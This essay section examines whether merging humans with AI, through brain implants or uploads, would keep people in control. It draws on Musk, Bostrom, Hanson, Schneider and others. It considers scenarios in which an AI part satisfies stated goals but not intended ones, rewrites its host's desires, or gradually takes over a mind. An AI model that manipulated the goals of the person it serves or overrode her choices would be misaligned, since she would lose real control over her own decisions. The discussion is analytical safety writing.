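In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), Musk suggested that people could supply the goals while AI does the work. Asked what use humans would be to a superintelligent species, he said there was an argument for them as "a source of will". He returned to his comparison with the brain, in which the smarter cortex works largely to satisfy the drives of the limbic system. He said phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the same drives, and that a benign AI might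 also be "simply trying to make the human limbic system happy".

Musk is right that the smarter part of a system doesn't have to set the system's goals. But the cortex and the limbic system share a body and can't live apart, whereas the AI part of a merged person could presumably run without the brain. Whether the AI kept serving the person's goals would depend on how its developers had built it.

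Evolution is a less encouraging example of setting goals once and leaving the rest to something smarter. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) points out that people don't try to have as many descendants as possible, and that couples in developed countries often have far fewer children than they could support. Natural selection gave people drives that used to lead to children, but people now satisfy those drives while using contraception. The AI part of a merged person might similarly satisfy her goals as she stated them without doing what she meant.

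The AI part of a merged person might also change the person's goals. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a machine programmed to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, which might do so by altering people's brains to give them desires that are easy to satisfy. An implant that writes into the brain would give the AI part direct access to the drives it was supposed to serve.

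Musk's answer also weakens his case for faster interfaces. In the same interview, he said that for an AI that communicates at terabits per second, dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree". But people who supply only the goals can do so in a few words over a slow link. If they need a fast link because they take part in the work, the work has to wait for them and premise 2 applies again.

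### Identifying with the AI part

A merged person might reject premise 3 because she doesn't think of the AI as separate from herself. People don't usually feel that their cortex is ruling them, and she might feel the same way about the AI. If the AI is part of her, then its decisions are her own.

One difficulty is that the brain might be only a tiny part of the merged person. Sotala and Yampolskiy report AI researcher Hugo de Garis's argument that computers could have so much more processing power than brains that a hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AI. If the two parts started out equal and the AI part doubled in power every year, the brain would provide less than 0.1% of the total after ten years. Kurzweil has made the same argument, although he supports merging. He expected connecting brains to computers to let people keep pace with AI for only a couple more decades.

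A small share of the processing can still carry a large share of the control. A thermostat uses almost no power, but it controls a building's temperature. A better test of control is whether the merged person would act differently if the human part wanted something different. If a merged investor grew attached to a company she owned and the AI part kept it for that reason, she would have some control, however small her brain's share of the thinking. She would not if the AI part sold it anyway, even if the sale felt like her own decision. A device that writes into the brain might be able to produce that feeling.

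Ethicists have begun to discuss a similar problem for brains linked to each other. Hazem Zohny and colleagues at the University of Oxford describe a range from loosely connected pairs to fully merged minds, and list loss of identity and psychological domination among the possible harms. A human is still in charge when one person dominates another, but if the AI part dominated a merged person, human values might no longer guide that person's decisions.

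### Competition inside the merged mind

Even if a merged person starts out in control, competition gives her reasons to hand over more. Bostrom describes how this could happen among uploads, people who have copied their minds into computers:

1. Engineers learn to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds.
2. Modules that follow a common standard work with more partners and earn more, so minds become more alike.
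3. Uploads stop doing arithmetic themselves and buy it from a specialist. Later they hire modules to put their thoughts into words, and finally ones that read their goals and manage their lives.
4. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves become like people who knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient, and over time they lose out to the others.

A person with an implant could go through much the same process. Suppose she repeatedly hands over a tenth of the decisions she still makes herself, and her income rises by 5 percent each time. After twenty such steps, she earns 2.65 times as much and makes 12 percent of her original decisions. No single step looks like giving up control, and at each one she can point to rivals who have already taken that step.

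The process might stop early if modules work well only with others that developed alongside them. The most efficient mind could then be about as complex as a human one. Bostrom considers this possible but sees no strong reason to expect it, because human minds may be the best design only within the limits of human neurons.

If modules keep competing, the ones that win might not be conscious. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a society with great wealth and technology but no one whose welfare matters, "a Disneyland with no children". Scott Alexander quotes this passage in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014). He thinks that extreme competition between minds that can edit themselves would remove everything that isn't productive, including love, art and hobbies. In such an economy, free will might become a formality, because you could choose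 any option, but "unless you pick Choice C you die instantly". A merged person might likewise keep her veto but be unable to use it without losing to her competitors.

Some faculties that seem useless might survive because they impress others. Only a healthy peacock can bear the burden of its tail, and humour or art might similarly show that a mind is capable. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve these faculties, since uploads could copy themselves without attracting a mate and auditors could inspect a mind directly.

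These are extreme scenarios, and Bostrom says only that we can't rule them out. They also assume strong competition. If competition is weaker, a merged person could keep the faculties she values and accept a lower income.

### Brain emulation

Copying a whole brain into software is the strongest case for merger, because it removes the biological limits on how fast the human part can think. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, but an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

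The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, describes an economy built on brain emulations, which he calls ems. Engineers would scan a brain, run a model with the same connections on a fast computer, train it for a job and copy it a million times. Once ems were cheap, "within perhaps a century", they would replace humans in most jobs, and the economy might double every few weeks.

An em avoids the problem of the slow veto. If it ran 1,000 times as fast as a person, it could make a five-hour decision in 18 seconds. In one hour it could study a plan for what felt like six weeks. But the extra time wouldn't necessarily make it a good judge of an AI's work. Correspondence chess players had days for every move and still came to add very little to their engines' analysis.

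Designed AI would have other advantages over a copied brain. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the roboticist Hans Moravec's argument that human minds evolved for a world very unlike a computer, so uploads would be less competitive than AI built for computers unless they became radically non-human. Programmers also have to make their software easy to change, but brains did not evolve to be easily changed. An upload could test changes on copies of itself and go back to the original if they failed, but it might find few that helped much. Sotala and Yampolskiy think it likely that AI will eventually outperform uploads in every field.

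The two technologies are also unlikely to arrive together. Yudkowsky's analogy is that it is easier to learn the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers. He and Soares make the same point with cyborg horses. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest an analogy that favours emulation, in which someone who knows nothing about architecture copies a sturdy house instead of designing one. Their analogy would matter if nobody could work out how to build intelligent machines, but by late 2026 AI agents were already doing long software projects and proving famous conjectures.

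In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that if ems are the first cheap AI with human-level ability, his book describes the world "at least for a while". In a talk on the book, he suggested that the period of very fast growth might last only a year or two before something else followed.

Brain emulation has so far reached the fruit fly. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Eon Systems presented a copy of a fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, that made a simulated body walk and groom itself but could not form memories. Researchers have mapped the wiring of several fly brains, including the male brain described in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing a neuron at roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, down from about $16,500 for the first worm mapped. At $100 each,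 reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

A wiring map also doesn't show how the neurons behave. No method can yet record every signal from nearly all of any animal's neurons at once. Stanford researchers plan to build a digital twin of the human brain from data they will collect over five years, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts that this is feasible.

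Ems would also compete with one another. Employers would copy the best workers who agreed to it, so most ems would eventually be ones who didn't mind being copied, or being deleted as long as another copy survived. An em would also depend on the security of its computer. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an attacker who seized the machine could replace the em with a copy of a mind loyal to the attacker.

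Hanson thinks people are too quick to reject such a future. In a passage reprinted in *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, he compares them to parents who disown their children, and advises them to consider the new era from its residents' point of view before rejecting it. This is sensible advice for judging whether ems would have good lives, but it doesn't show that people alive today would control what happened, since the ems who kept today's values might lose out.

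### Whether the person survives

A person can't stay in control through a merger that kills her, a possibility the philosopher Susan Schneider raises in an excerpt from *Artificial You* (2019) published in Nautilus. If microchips can't be conscious, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness with them would leave what philosophers call a zombie, which behaves like the person but experiences nothing. Even if chips can be conscious, someone who changes too much may become a different person. Schneider also wrote in the Financial Times that Neuralink's project could amount to "suicide for the human mind" (reported in The Next Web, 2019).

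Whether she is right depends on what a person is. She compares three views:

| View | What a person essentially is | Could she survive the replacement of her brain? |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Her memories and overall mental configuration | Yes, if the configuration stays intact |
| Brain-based materialism | The matter of her body and brain | No |
| No-self view | Nothing, because the self is an illusion | There is no person to survive |

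Kurzweil holds a version of the first view called patternism. He compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The pattern lasts for hours or even years, while the water changes every millisecond.

Schneider replies with an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. When the scan ends, he is still in the scanning tube and still dying. The android has the same pattern, so patternism implies that both are Jake, but only one of them can be. Schneider considers adding the condition that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. Only the man in the tube meets this condition, so uploading would give Jake a replacement but wouldn't save him.

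Gradual change avoids the duplication problem. *How humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical implant that grows slowly until it produces most of a person's consciousness, and argues that the resulting mind would still be continuous with the original. No duplicate is ever made, and the person's path through space and time has no gaps. This is a good answer to the duplication problem, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a person is her brain. It also doesn't help if chips can't be conscious, because consciousness could be lost slowly as well as suddenly.

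Continuity doesn't guarantee control either. The post also describes an implant that acts like a quiet voice in the head, then grows louder until it takes over the whole mind. If the person noticed early enough, she could remove it. If she didn't, the change could still be gradual enough to count as survival, even though nothing she once cared about would guide her actions. Gradual merger may be the safest way to remain the same person, but it also makes a loss of control hard to notice. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about whole societies.

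Sotala and Yampolskiy think that questions of identity matter little for reducing the danger from AI, because uploads who protected humanity would be useful even if they weren't conscious or weren't the same people as the originals. That may be true for everyone else, but a person deciding whether to upload would still want to know whether they would survive. Schneider (2019), in *The Future of the Mind*, says that such choices should belong to individuals and to the wider culture, not to AI companies. If people who replace more of their brains do better at work, competition could push them to replace more than they can survive before anyone knows where that limit is.

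### Falling behind without losing influence

The argument so far has assumed that merged people must keep up with autonomous AI to stay in control. Bostrom distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. A group can lose its resources until it dies out, or it can survive in undiminished numbers while its share of the world's wealth shrinks. Merged people could lose relative competitiveness, which is how well they do compared with autonomous AI, but keep absolute competitiveness, which means having enough resources and influence to live as they choose.

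*Superintelligence 18* argues that biological humans would do quite well if they owned some capital, kept most of it and didn't multiply too fast. The economist Bryan Caplan points out in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It) that biological humans in Hanson's scenario earn no wages but enjoy "immense prosperity". Bostrom is less confident that humans could stop more efficient competitors from taking their property in the long run.

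People could also prosper without having influence. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy describes a future in which people are safe and alive but decide nothing, "like animals in a zoo". Caplan expects people to stay in charge of politics and business as long as AIs are psychologically like robots. If AIs are psychologically like humans, he thinks ems (emulated human minds) would probably do terrible things to the first people they met. If he is right, copying human minds to keep people in control could create rivals with human ambitions.

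Whether people keep their influence therefore depends on the autonomous AI as well as on how merged people perform.

| | AI shares people's aims, or rules restrict it | AI has other aims and no restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| **Merged people keep up** | They keep their influence, but might have kept it without merging | They can defend their interests if their own AI parts still serve them |
| **Merged people fall behind** | They can keep their influence with a shrinking share of wealth | They probably lose their influence and perhaps their property |

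### Merger as a safety plan

As a safety plan, merger has to work in the cases in the right-hand column, where nothing else protects people. It works there only if merged people keep up and their AI parts reliably serve them. Meeting the second condition requires building a very capable AI that does what people want, which is the problem merger was supposed to avoid. Developers who could solve that problem for an implant could probably solve it for an autonomous AI too.

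A supporter could answer that a connection to the brain would make the problem easier. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the idea that an AI could work out an upload's goals directly from its brain and ask the upload to correct mistakes. This might give a fuller picture of what someone values than their words do. But a few volunteers could provide the data, so the argument supports studying brains without showing that everyone should merge.

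Merged people would also need protection from rivals who handed over more to AI. Bostrom suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep the faculties people value. This would be more efficient than a ban because minds could still outsource where it helped most. A country that did this alone would fall behind the others, so he concludes that the policy would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, though this could be an alliance or even a shared moral code. A singleton could also restrict autonomous AI directly.

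Merger is more promising as a way to gain time for AI safety research. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest uploading a team of researchers and running them much faster than everyone else, giving them years of thinking time before others caught up. The team would not have to outperform AI forever, and nobody else would have to merge. But its members would need to be extremely trustworthy, because they could become very powerful. The plan also works best if uploading arrives before highly capable AI, which now looks unlikely unless governments or companies hold AI back.
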